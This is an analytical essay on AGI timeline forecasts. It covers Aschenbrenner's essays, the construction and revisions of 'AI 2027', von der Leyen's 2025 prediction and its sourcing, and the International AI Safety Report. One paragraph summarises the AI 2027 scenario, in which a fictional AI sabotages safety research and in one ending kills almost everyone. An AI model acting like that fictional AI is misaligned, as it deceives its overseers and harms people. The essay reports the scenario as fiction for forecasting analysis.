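Aschenbrenner (2024) measured progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in algorithms. A new method that gets the same result from a tenth of the chips counts as much as buying ten times as many chips.

He began by comparing the ability of GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler's and that of GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student's. Training compute had grown by a factor of 2,000 to 10,000 between the two models, and better algorithms had added the equivalent of another one or two orders of magnitude.

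He then assumed that the trends would continue. The abstract for a seminar he gave that September, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), puts the growth of compute at about half an order of magnitude a year and the gains from better algorithms at about the same. Together they multiply effective compute by ten each year, or by 10,000 in four years. That would be another jump about as big as the last one, from the level of a high-school student to that of an expert.

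He expected further gains from "unhobbling", or removing handicaps that stop a model from using what it already knows. For example, models reason better when they can work through a problem step by step. With tools and the ability to work on long projects, a chatbot would become an agent that could do any job a person can do remotely, which was his definition of AGI.

One of those jobs is AI research. He argued that millions of copies of the AGI could do ten years' worth of research in less than a year, and produce superintelligence about a year after AGI. The first country to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, so China would try to steal it. He therefore thought that the US government would take over AGI development within a few years, and that much of the existing work on regulating AI companies was misdirected.

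Aschenbrenner's estimate of compute growth was modest, at half an order of magnitude (about threefold) a year, while Epoch AI found that training compute was growing four- to fivefold. The weakest step in his argument is converting compute into school years. A high-school student can learn a new job over several months, which GPT-4 couldn't do, and nobody has measured how many orders of magnitude separate a student from an expert. If the gap is eight orders of magnitude rather than four, the same trend lines reach AGI in 2031. It would probably take longer, because Aschenbrenner expected growth to slow around 2030, when companies could no longer keep multiplying their spending.

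He answered several objections in advance. Developers had already used most of the good text on the internet, but he thought models learned from it very inefficiently and that researchers would find better methods. He accepted that automated researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for experiments, so 100,000 times as much research labour might not speed up progress 100,000-fold, but he said he would be surprised if it didn't speed it up tenfold. The tenfold figure is a reasonable guess, but he had no measurement to support it.

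### How the authors built "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI has almost automated coding by early 2027. China steals the model. The AI then improves its successors so quickly that superintelligence arrives by December. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, someone leaks a memo to *The New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design, and humans narrowly keep control.

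The authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on trend data, war games, comments from experts and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. In *50* (2026), an interview on the AXRP podcast, co-author Eli Lifland said they had also tried to write an ending in which the world has much more time to make AI safe, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic.

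Lifland conceded that many of the story's details were individually unlikely. He and his co-authors gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI in their story develops. But a story containing only the most likely event of each month would be too uneventful. It would never include an event with a 3% chance each month, although such an event has about a two in three chance of happening at least once in three years.

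The team settled on 2027 before it did most of its modelling, so its timeline model is better described as a check on the date than as its source. When the project began in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, meaning he thought there was a 50% chance it would arrive by then. The team built the model late in the project, and Lifland said that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so they made few changes.

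*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that codes as well as the company's best engineer but 30 times faster, and is efficient enough that the company could run 30 copies for every human engineer on 5% of its computing power. One of its two methods extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons. It started from 15 minutes, the length of task that the best model could complete 80% of the time in March 2025, and assumed that this length was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic both gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

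A simplified calculation shows how much depends on these assumptions:

| Task length needed for a superhuman coder | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic's estimate) | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years of work (Lifland's estimate) | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The full model also accounted for AI speeding up its own development, which makes the forecast dates earlier, and for the time needed to make the coder fast and cheap, which makes them later. The other method started from a set of AI research tasks and added up the months needed to close each remaining gap, such as working on large codebases or without outside feedback. The forecasters estimated several of those gaps mostly by judgement.

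After allowing for factors outside the models, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Three professional forecasters had a combined median of 2033. All three medians were later than early 2027, when the coder arrives in the story.

### The critics and the changing dates

One critic argued in *Comments on AI 2027* that the title was odd because the forecasters' own median dates were later, so events would discredit the warning just before people needed it. A reply from the forecasters' side was that 2027 was roughly the single year each of them considered most likely. Both statements can be true, because a forecaster can give 2027 a higher probability than any other year and still think AGI will probably come later. But few readers would infer this from the title, and the forecasters added an explanation to the website in November 2025.

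The most detailed attack on the model came from a blogger called titotal, who objected, among other things, to the assumption that doublings of task length would keep getting faster. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months. Task length would become infinite by December 2028, even if it had started at one second. Lifland accepted some of titotal's technical points and changed the model, but rejected the broader argument that such exercises have little value. The authors also admitted that a graph they had posted on Twitter did not show a typical result from their model.

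Revisions in May 2025 moved Lifland's medians under the two methods from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. The forecasters later found a bug that overstated how much AI would speed up research along the way, making one method's median about nine months too early. They disclosed both changes on the original page, so an official who had relied on the April figures could have found them, though probably only by going back to look.

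The authors have since moved their AGI forecasts both earlier and later. They define AGI strictly, as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

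Newspapers noticed the move to later dates. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the forecasters now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that reporters had compared the year it once considered most likely with its new median forecasts. The complaint was fair, though the title *AI 2027* made the mistake easy to make. Three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI agents had improved at coding faster than the group expected.

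### Read, quoted or acted on

"AI 2027" reached a large audience. According to *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, a second-hand account, the website received nearly a million visits and Vice President JD Vance reportedly read the scenario. Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, interviewed Kokotajlo on 15 May 2025 (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Kokotajlo and Lifland also explained the scenario to a national security audience on a Lawfare podcast.

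If Vance read the story, that would show only that his staff let it reach him or that he found it himself, not that he believed it. According to Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, Douthat asked about AI's downsides in his own interview with Vance but said he didn't want to talk about existential risk. Vance's answer is therefore poor evidence of what he thought about a story that ends with human extinction.

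It would be better evidence if politicians quoted the essays. The website for a book about the danger of superintelligence has a page titled *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* It collects politicians' remarks on the subject, many from the summer of 2025, to show that officials were listening, but none of the remarks mentions either Aschenbrenner or "AI 2027". Some express similar ideas. One politician talked about AI reaching "escape velocity" through recursive self-improvement, and another said that the race to be first in AI might be a race to be the first to lose control. But the second speaker credited "Dr. Hinton or others", and both ideas are older than "AI 2027". One lawmaker did give a timeline, one to three years, but attributed it to testimony before the committee.

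"Situational Awareness" is the essay officials are most likely to have acted on. Five months after Aschenbrenner predicted a state-led AGI project, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program". But the commission could have reached that idea without the essay, since its job is to consider competition with China and the Manhattan Project is an obvious model for a crash programme. Buchanan, who explained his change of mind more fully than any other official, attributed it to trend lines.

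### Stories, tables and state legislators

Lifland told AXRP that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to finish it. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. He spent much less time on the project than the main authors, but Lifland thought his rewriting probably contributed a great deal to its success.

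A story also shows officials what they might have to do, whereas a table with a median AGI date of 2030 leaves them to work that out. In "AI 2027", officials discover a theft, read a leaked memo and have to vote within weeks, so a reader in government is likely to ask how their own office would cope.

The same detail can mislead readers, because each added event makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true. If five independent events each have a 60% chance, all five will happen only about 8% of the time. A reader who finds every step believable can easily be far too confident in the whole story.

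*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports the best experiment on how such messages affect politicians. In late 2021, before either text appeared, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators, randomly assigning each legislator one of six messages. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a face recognition error. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The messages also differed in whether they stressed technological competition or ethics.

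The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar that December. Their journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control message and stories raised it by 34%. They concluded that the two worked equally well. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 legislators had engaged with the control message, about 13 would have engaged with either of the other two. Messages about ethics and messages about competition also did equally well. Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more responsive.

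The experiment suggests that stories are at least as good as facts at getting a politician's attention, even on a technical subject, but it gives no evidence that they are better. It can't show whether anyone changed their mind, because legislators might click on a link out of curiosity, or their staff might click on it for them. The emails were also short, were sent a year before ChatGPT came out and had nothing to do with AGI timelines. The main advantage of "AI 2027" may have been that people shared it, which few would do with a table of median forecasts.

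### What the insiders knew and what they stood to gain

Officials had reason to listen to people who had recently worked at OpenAI, and Kokotajlo also had a good forecasting record. In 2021 he published a forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that the forecast could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Alexander was a co-author of AI 2027 and hardly neutral, but anyone can compare the 2021 forecast with events.

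Inside knowledge seems to explain little of the change in Kokotajlo's timeline. According to the AI Futures Project's reconstruction, his median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. He joined OpenAI in 2022, and his median then fell from 2029 to 2027. About 40 years of the change came before he had access to the company's secrets. Even the last two years are hard to attribute to those secrets, because his median reached 2027 in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT.

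Aschenbrenner also relied mostly on public trends, and wrote that taking AGI by 2027 seriously required no "esoteric beliefs". His position as an insider mattered more on questions that public evidence could not settle, such as whether a shortage of training data would stop progress. Companies were keeping their best ideas secret, so readers could not assess them, but he noted that Amodei, who presumably knew some of them, did not expect the shortage to stop progress.

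Aschenbrenner still had a financial interest in AGI forecasts after leaving OpenAI. He launched an investment fund for AGI alongside his essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He stood to benefit if investors believed his forecast, so the essays don't count as independent analysis. The fund is also some evidence that he was sincere, since he would presumably do badly if AI stalled. Aschenbrenner says he was fired for sharing a safety document with outside experts for feedback, which OpenAI regarded as leaking sensitive information.

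"AI 2027" came from a forecasting group with less obvious financial interests. But the group was best known for predicting AGI soon, and it would lose much of its audience if AGI looked remote. It still published later median dates for AGI in 2025 and put up with the headlines, which suggests that this didn't sway it much.

### The forecasts in late 2026

"AI 2027" made many predictions specific enough to grade. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had co-written the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as it had predicted. By August, the AI Futures Project estimated the pace at 70–90%. The scenario had correctly predicted that coding automation would be the main development of early 2026, and its estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close. But in its mid-2026 chapter,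 China's government merges the country's AI projects and gives priority to acquiring computing power, and the AI Futures Project saw no sign of this. The group also doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic were as secure as the fictional OpenBrain.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then abruptly changed their view in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues used these figures to calculate that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. All of them expected AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down, and they put the chance of AGI by the end of that year at between 35% and 65%.

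This forecast depends heavily on the pace of progress, which is uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, AI would probably be helping less than the scenario assumed for early 2026. Outsiders cannot narrow the range themselves because of Anthropic's redactions.

Tadepalli (2026) made a more basic objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. Evidence that AI is accelerating AI research shows only that AI is getting better at AI research. People with longer timelines mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to a system that beats experts in every field, because it may require real-world data that developers can collect only slowly. METR's study didn't examine that step. The objection also applies to Aschenbrenner, who assumed that automated researchers would solve problems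 such as robotics fairly quickly.

The insiders have so far predicted the pace of AI progress better than most of their critics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, who have strong records in geopolitical forecasting, had underestimated AI progress the most. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

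Forecasters who now agree that AI is moving fast still disagree about what comes next. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reported that Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. The researcher Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20%. Either probability is high enough that an official could reasonably begin planning.

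Aschenbrenner's forecast is harder to grade because he gave no probabilities, and 2027 has not yet arrived. The trends he extrapolated have continued, and AI agents can now complete some software tasks that take a skilled person a week. But Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work suggest agents can't yet replace a remote employee. His political forecast is further from coming true. The US government has begun to restrict the release of some frontier models, but companies still run the leading AGI projects.

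## The European Commission President's forecast of May 2025

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that when governments negotiated the current budget, in 2019 and 2020, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year", which moved the date forward by about 24 years, to 2026. The Commission later had to disclose the source of her date, whereas Ben Buchanan had not said which trend lines convinced him.

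The forecast was a small part of an argument about the EU budget. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), von der Leyen complained that the EU commits 90% of its budget in advance and has flexibility over less than 4%. AI was her first example of something budget planners can't foresee, followed by storms, floods and heatwaves. She called it "simply impossible" to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period.

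A one-year forecast was an odd choice for that argument, because if the 2020 forecast had been wrong by 24 years, the audience had little reason to trust its replacement. She needed only the weaker claim that expert opinion had shifted a lot since 2020, which was true and easy to document.

### What the Commission disclosed

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, requested the evidence behind the forecast under the EU's rules on access to documents. The Commission took about three months to answer. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025) reports that the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four people: Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Yoshua Bengio and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Three of the four lead companies that gain from high expectations of AI,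 so their agreement did not amount to three independent opinions. Most later accounts omit Bengio, the academic.

L'Indipendente lists the names without the statements, but all four had spoken publicly about timing, and their statements fit "next year" poorly. Amodei came closest, writing in an October 2024 essay that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He defined powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) contrasts this definition with several looser ones. Altman's best-known claim from that winter, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, gave no date. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites it in a passage on how companies pitch to investors. Huang had said in 2024 that AI might pass any human test within five years, or by 2029. Bengio had told the US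 Senate that human-level AI could take a few years or a few decades.

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, found that company heads were generally predicting AGI in 2 to 5 years. Counting from the speech, that means 2027 to 2030.

The people the Commission named therefore supported "soon" and, in one case, "possibly next year", whereas von der Leyen said "we expect". Her forecast can fairly be defended on the grounds that she said only that AI would *approach* human reasoning, and a system due in 2028 would be approaching it in 2026. But that system would also be approaching it in 2025 and 2027, so on this reading the date means very little.

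At least one web address in the Commission's reply carried a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT. The ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had not disclosed its use of AI. A Commission spokesperson answered that staff had their own GPT tool and that "there is always human oversight", according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. Using a chatbot to find a link is a minor fault, since anyone can check the link by opening it.

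The tag matters more for tracing where the forecast came from, because someone at the Commission may have asked ChatGPT for sources only after the ICCL's request arrived. If so, the list shows how officials defended the sentence in the autumn, and the speechwriter could have relied on something else in May, or on no particular source.

### The open letter and the Commission's reply

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported signatories from Europe, the UK and North America, and the total passed 200 within days. Their fields included computer science, cognitive science, ethics and sociology, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. The signatories also asked the Commission to examine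 AI companies' marketing claims carefully and to seek impartial scientific evidence.

The letter names the three executives but not Bengio (quoted at length in peberanek, 2025, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*). The signatories dismissed the executives' remarks as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reported that they also argued that relying on technology executives could make the Commission worse at regulating their companies.

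The point about regulation is a good one whether or not the forecast was right. The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so its staff have to judge developers' claims about those models. A junior official will find that harder now that the president has publicly repeated the developers' expectations.

The argument about profit is weaker, because a financial interest is a reason to check a claim but doesn't make it false. The signatories called the forecast "inaccurate" seven weeks before the year it referred to began. They also wanted "formal proof", which nobody can supply for a forecast about technology. By CADE's account, they said that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. But some data did exist. METR had published its time-horizon trend that March, and in July models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal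 standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though neither result showed that human-level reasoning was a year away.

There was independent evidence against the forecast. Two months before the speech, Salvaggio had described a survey of 475 AI researchers by their main American association. In it, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The association asked whether scaling would work, not when AGI would arrive, so a researcher who expected a new method to succeed by 2027 could have given the same answer. Still, a speechwriter who had read the survey would probably have chosen a weaker verb than "expect".

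Other people made von der Leyen's claim stronger when they repeated it. She had said AI would "approach" human reasoning, but MLex summarized her as saying it would reach human-level reasoning, and Combs said the remark was about superintelligence, a word von der Leyen didn't use.

RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports a Commission spokesperson's reply that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was "moving faster than older forecasts suggested" and that planning therefore had to stay flexible. The spokesperson neither defended the date nor withdrew it. The speech had needed only this modest argument about faster progress, but the reply doesn't match what von der Leyen said. "We expect this to happen already next year" is a prediction, unless by "approach" she meant something well short of human level.

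Other European politicians have made similar remarks without having to account for them. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, said that machines now surpass humans in intelligence. Shrishak and Birhane (2025) report in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that he offered no evidence and endorsed Huang in the same speech. Shrishak, who works for the ICCL, and Birhane are both critics of the Commission. Von der Leyen's forecast may have been no worse sourced than Wildberger's claim, but someone asked what hers was based on.

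### Where 2050 came from

Von der Leyen gave no source for the older date either, but it was at least close to what forecasters were saying when governments negotiated the budget. Negele and colleagues review several of these forecasts. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI, using the human brain and evolution as guides to how much they would need. Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance by 2030 and 47% by 2050. That year the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put AGI about 50 years away. Models based on the track record of other research efforts mostly gave dates in the second half of the century or later.

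None of these estimates came from a company selling AI, and Cotra set out her assumptions so that others could dispute them. Even if a speechwriter simply picked the old date as a round number, it therefore had better independent support than the new one, though it now looks far less plausible.

The two dates may not refer to the same thing. The forecasts from 2020 were about AGI, or about AI with effects as large as the industrial revolution's. Approaching human reasoning is easier than either. If 2050 was a date for AGI and 2026 a date for something weaker, part of the 24-year change came from a change in what was being forecast.

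Metaculus allows a cleaner comparison because it tracks a single demanding definition of AGI that includes robotics. By late 2024, its forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. Their median date had moved about 40 years earlier since 2020, a much larger shift than von der Leyen's, but it was still later than hers. Someone who trusted those forecasters could not have expected AGI in 2026, but could have said that the likely wait had fallen from 50 years to about seven, which would have supported her case for a flexible budget just as well.

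### Whether 2026 bore the forecast out

No one has agreed on a test for approaching human reasoning, so the answer depends on which test one chooses.

If the test is solving hard problems with clear answers, AI passed it long ago, and von der Leyen's forecast was, if anything, too cautious. The Olympiad results came two months after her speech, and a year later OpenAI's Astra produced advances in mathematics that very few people could have made.

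Models look less capable when they do ordinary work. Negele and colleagues describe a "jagged frontier" in 2025, when models that excelled at difficult maths exams could miss a fourth stripe added to an Adidas logo, and Anthropic's Claude couldn't reliably run a small vending machine business. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still fell short when Epoch AI tried them on its own staff's work. Much of that work also requires reasoning, but of a kind that is harder to grade.

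If the test is AGI, the forecast will be wrong unless AGI arrives in the last weeks of December 2026, which seems unlikely. In mid-2026, Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, still treated AGI as a future event. Its *AGI Preparedness* (2026) called arrival between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, likely enough to plan for. Negele and colleagues had given the same window.

Von der Leyen's forecast has proved correct on a natural reading of "approach", the word she used. AI is now much better than most people at several kinds of reasoning, and close enough at others for the comparison to be sensible. Anyone who took her to mean that machines would match people at everything was misled, though partly by their own interpretation.

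The progress of 2026 does not make her sourcing any better. If an official predicts a good harvest because a fertiliser salesman promised one, the harvest may be good, but asking the salesman was still a poor method, and an official who keeps using it will eventually be wrong. Careful, disinterested forecasters can also be badly wrong, as the 2050 date shows. The signatories of the open letter treated a weak source as proof that the claim was false. Anyone who now cites the progress of 2026 to defend the Commission's methods makes the reverse mistake of judging the source by how the claim turned out.

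A correct forecast is some evidence that the forecaster is reliable. Negele and colleagues note that company heads had been comparatively accurate about earlier jumps in ability, and were probably too optimistic by several years rather than by decades. In May 2025, an official could have used that record to add a few years to the executives' range of 2027 to 2030, which gives the early 2030s, close to the Metaculus median.

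### What depended on the sentence

Very little policy seems to have depended on the forecast. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of about €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034, which von der Leyen described as "more flexible" in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. But she had also based the case for flexibility on the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and a run of natural disasters, which would have been enough to justify it without AI.

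The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan uses bolder language than the speech. It forecasts that the next generation of frontier models will bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The plan gives no year, although "next generation" suggests a short wait. The Commission published it in April 2025, a month before the speech, so the speech can't have inspired it. Both probably came from the same assumptions inside the Commission.

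Shrishak and Birhane argue that such language turns company speculation into policy, at a cost to taxpayers. They cite the EU's aim of tripling its data centre capacity in five to seven years, a chatbot for Commission staff that will cost about €7 million over three years, and nearly €200 million that the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services between 2020 and 2024. These examples don't support the argument well. The cloud payments came before the speech and the plan, and a staff chatbot could be worth €7 million even if models never improved again. Data centres are a better example, because talk of AGI makes it easier to ask for more of them, but demand for existing AI services is also a reason to build them.

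The Commission did not act as if it expected human-level reasoning within a year. In the same speech, von der Leyen promised that farm subsidies and regional funds would be central to a budget running until 2034. Later that year, Negele and colleagues reviewed the EU's AI strategies and found them increasingly ambitious but too poorly integrated to deal with AGI. They also judged that Europe had little awareness of progress at the frontier. They recommended that von der Leyen commission a report on preparing for AGI, modelled on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness.

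After a G7 roundtable with AI executives in June 2026, von der Leyen again stressed the speed of AI progress, writing that AI was developing exponentially, according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. The Commission's AI Office has also convened an Expert Forum on Frontier AI, whose members discuss where the technology is heading and what Europe should do about it, as the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* describes. Their discussions could inform the Commission's future forecasts.

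## International scientific assessments

In autumn 2023, Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen called for a global panel on AI like the one on climate change. Governments have since set up two scientific assessments. The older and more detailed one is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and the other comes from a United Nations panel that Bengio co-chairs. The Safety Report describes how experts disagree about the pace of progress and leaves governments to judge when AGI might arrive.

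### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the EU, the UN and the countries present agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. The first version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2024), came out six months later, with contributions from 75 experts. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest version, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

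A team of about 30 writes the text, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the result. Staff at UK AISI (the British government's AI testing institute) and Mila (Bengio's research institute in Montreal) run the secretariat.

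The government nominees can comment on the text but can't veto it. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line, which makes them slower to produce but harder for a government to disown. Nominees who still disagreed with the final text of the interim report could have their objections printed at the back, and only Ireland's nominee did so. He found the tone "excessively negative" but did not object to the report's description of the pace of progress.

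An official from the US Commerce Department sat on the panel for the 2024 and January 2025 editions. The 2026 edition lists nominees from 29 countries but none from the United States, and doesn't explain the absence. The lack of a US nominee probably made the report easier for US officials to ignore.

Bengio kept company representatives out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. Reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft commented on the January 2025 edition, and OpenAI joined them for the 2026 edition. The writers put an asterisk next to any source that an AI company published and any preprint with at least half its authors at one, so officials can see which findings depend on developers. For example, most of the studies linking computing power to better performance have an asterisk, but the main estimates of how fast computing power is growing do not.

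Bengio does not sell a frontier model, but he is not neutral about AI's dangers, having signed several open letters about them. His senior advisers have included Geoffrey Hinton, who shares his worries, and Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that AGI is near. Such wide disagreement among the advisers made some hedging in the report inevitable.

### How each edition described the pace of progress

Bengio, Fox and colleagues (2025) published the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* in January. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) added two short updates in the autumn.

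| Edition | Future pace of progress | Other information for planners |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | Some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely"; others thought extremely rapid progress "possible or likely" | By the end of 2026, training would use 40 to 100 times as much compute as in 2023, if trends continued |
| January 2025 | "Anything from slow to extremely rapid" | About 100 times by the end of 2026 and 10,000 times by 2030, if trends continued |
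| October 2025 (update) | No overall forecast | Recent gains on tests, and failures at realistic work |
| November 2025 (update) | No overall forecast | Progress on safeguards |
| February 2026 | "Little expert consensus" on which path was most likely | Four scenarios for 2030 and a few probabilities |

In the interim report, one group of experts thought a slowdown was clearly the most likely outcome, while some of the other group thought very fast progress was possible but not necessarily likely. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 dropped that distinction and said that expert opinion and the available evidence supported slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress. The new wording was probably fair to everyone involved, but it gave planners less information about which outcomes experts considered likely.

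In the October 2025 update, Bengio wrote that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". The update reported measured progress but also poor results on realistic work. For instance, the best AI agents completed only 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software company, and the best model completed 12% of open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip.

The 2026 edition used four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, each with a historical parallel. If progress stalled, as the speed of passenger aircraft did around 1960, AI in 2030 would be able to do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably. If it slowed, as the discovery of antibiotics did, AI systems would be useful assistants. If it continued, as improvements in computer chips did for five decades, AI could do many professional computer tasks that take a person a month. If it accelerated,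 as DNA sequencing did, AI would match or surpass people at cognitive tasks.

In 2016, the White House's science council told officials that general AI was at least decades away. Ten years later, in a report that 29 governments had helped to review, Bengio and colleagues described four scenarios they called plausible, the last of which was AGI by 2030 under most definitions.

The writers gave no probabilities for the four scenarios and did not claim they were equally likely. The first scenario assumed that abilities would stop improving after 2025. It has already failed for software, because by November 2026 models could complete programming tasks that take a person a week. Without probabilities, nobody can say how much that result should have surprised the writers.

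The report's figures for computing power are more precise, but they also need to be read with care. The January 2025 edition projected that the largest training run would use about 100 times as much compute as GPT-4 by the end of 2026. By the middle of that year, the largest known run had used about 25 times as much. The 2026 edition gives two figures for growth by 2030. Its summary box says that training compute could grow 125-fold without hitting hard limits, while the main text says that the current trend would multiply it by about 3,000. At fivefold growth a year, the first increase would take three years and the second about five.

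### Bengio's late note on o3

Work on the January 2025 edition stopped on 5 December 2024. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note at the front of the report. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including him, had thought "out of reach until recently". He took the results as evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate". Footnotes to the key findings, including the one about future pace, referred to this note.

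The note relied largely on OpenAI's own claims about o3. OpenAI had not released the model, and Bengio pointed out that there was no public information about how well it did real work. The abstract reasoning test was a partial exception, because its questions were semi-secret and its creator, François Chollet, reported the score himself. If Bengio had left o3 out until someone had checked the other results, governments would have received a report that was already out of date.

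The note left the main finding unchanged because "anything from slow to extremely rapid" covered o3, as it would have covered any other result. If the report's December text had put the chance of rapid progress at 30%, Bengio could have raised the figure in January, and officials would have seen how much o3 had changed his view.

### What a planner can do with "experts disagree"

Telling a government that experts disagree is accurate but doesn't help it decide how much to spend. Suppose a £100 million programme would prevent £2 billion of damage if AI progress suddenly accelerated. The programme is worth funding if the chance of acceleration is above 5%. A planner who knows only that acceleration is "plausible" can't tell whether the chance is above 5%, since people use the word for chances of 2% and of 40%.

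The 2026 edition included one such estimate. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Both figures are above the 5% threshold, so the planner could fund the programme without deciding which group to believe. If the programme cost £300 million, the threshold would be 15%, and the planner would have to choose between them. I would lean towards the AI experts, because superforecasters have underestimated recent AI progress the most.

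Forecasters in the same study estimated 18% for a world in which AI beats human researchers at month-long projects. This was presumably the superforecasters' figure, since the AI experts had already said 20%. If so, much of the disagreement was about whether AI would reach that milestone, a specific development officials can watch for.

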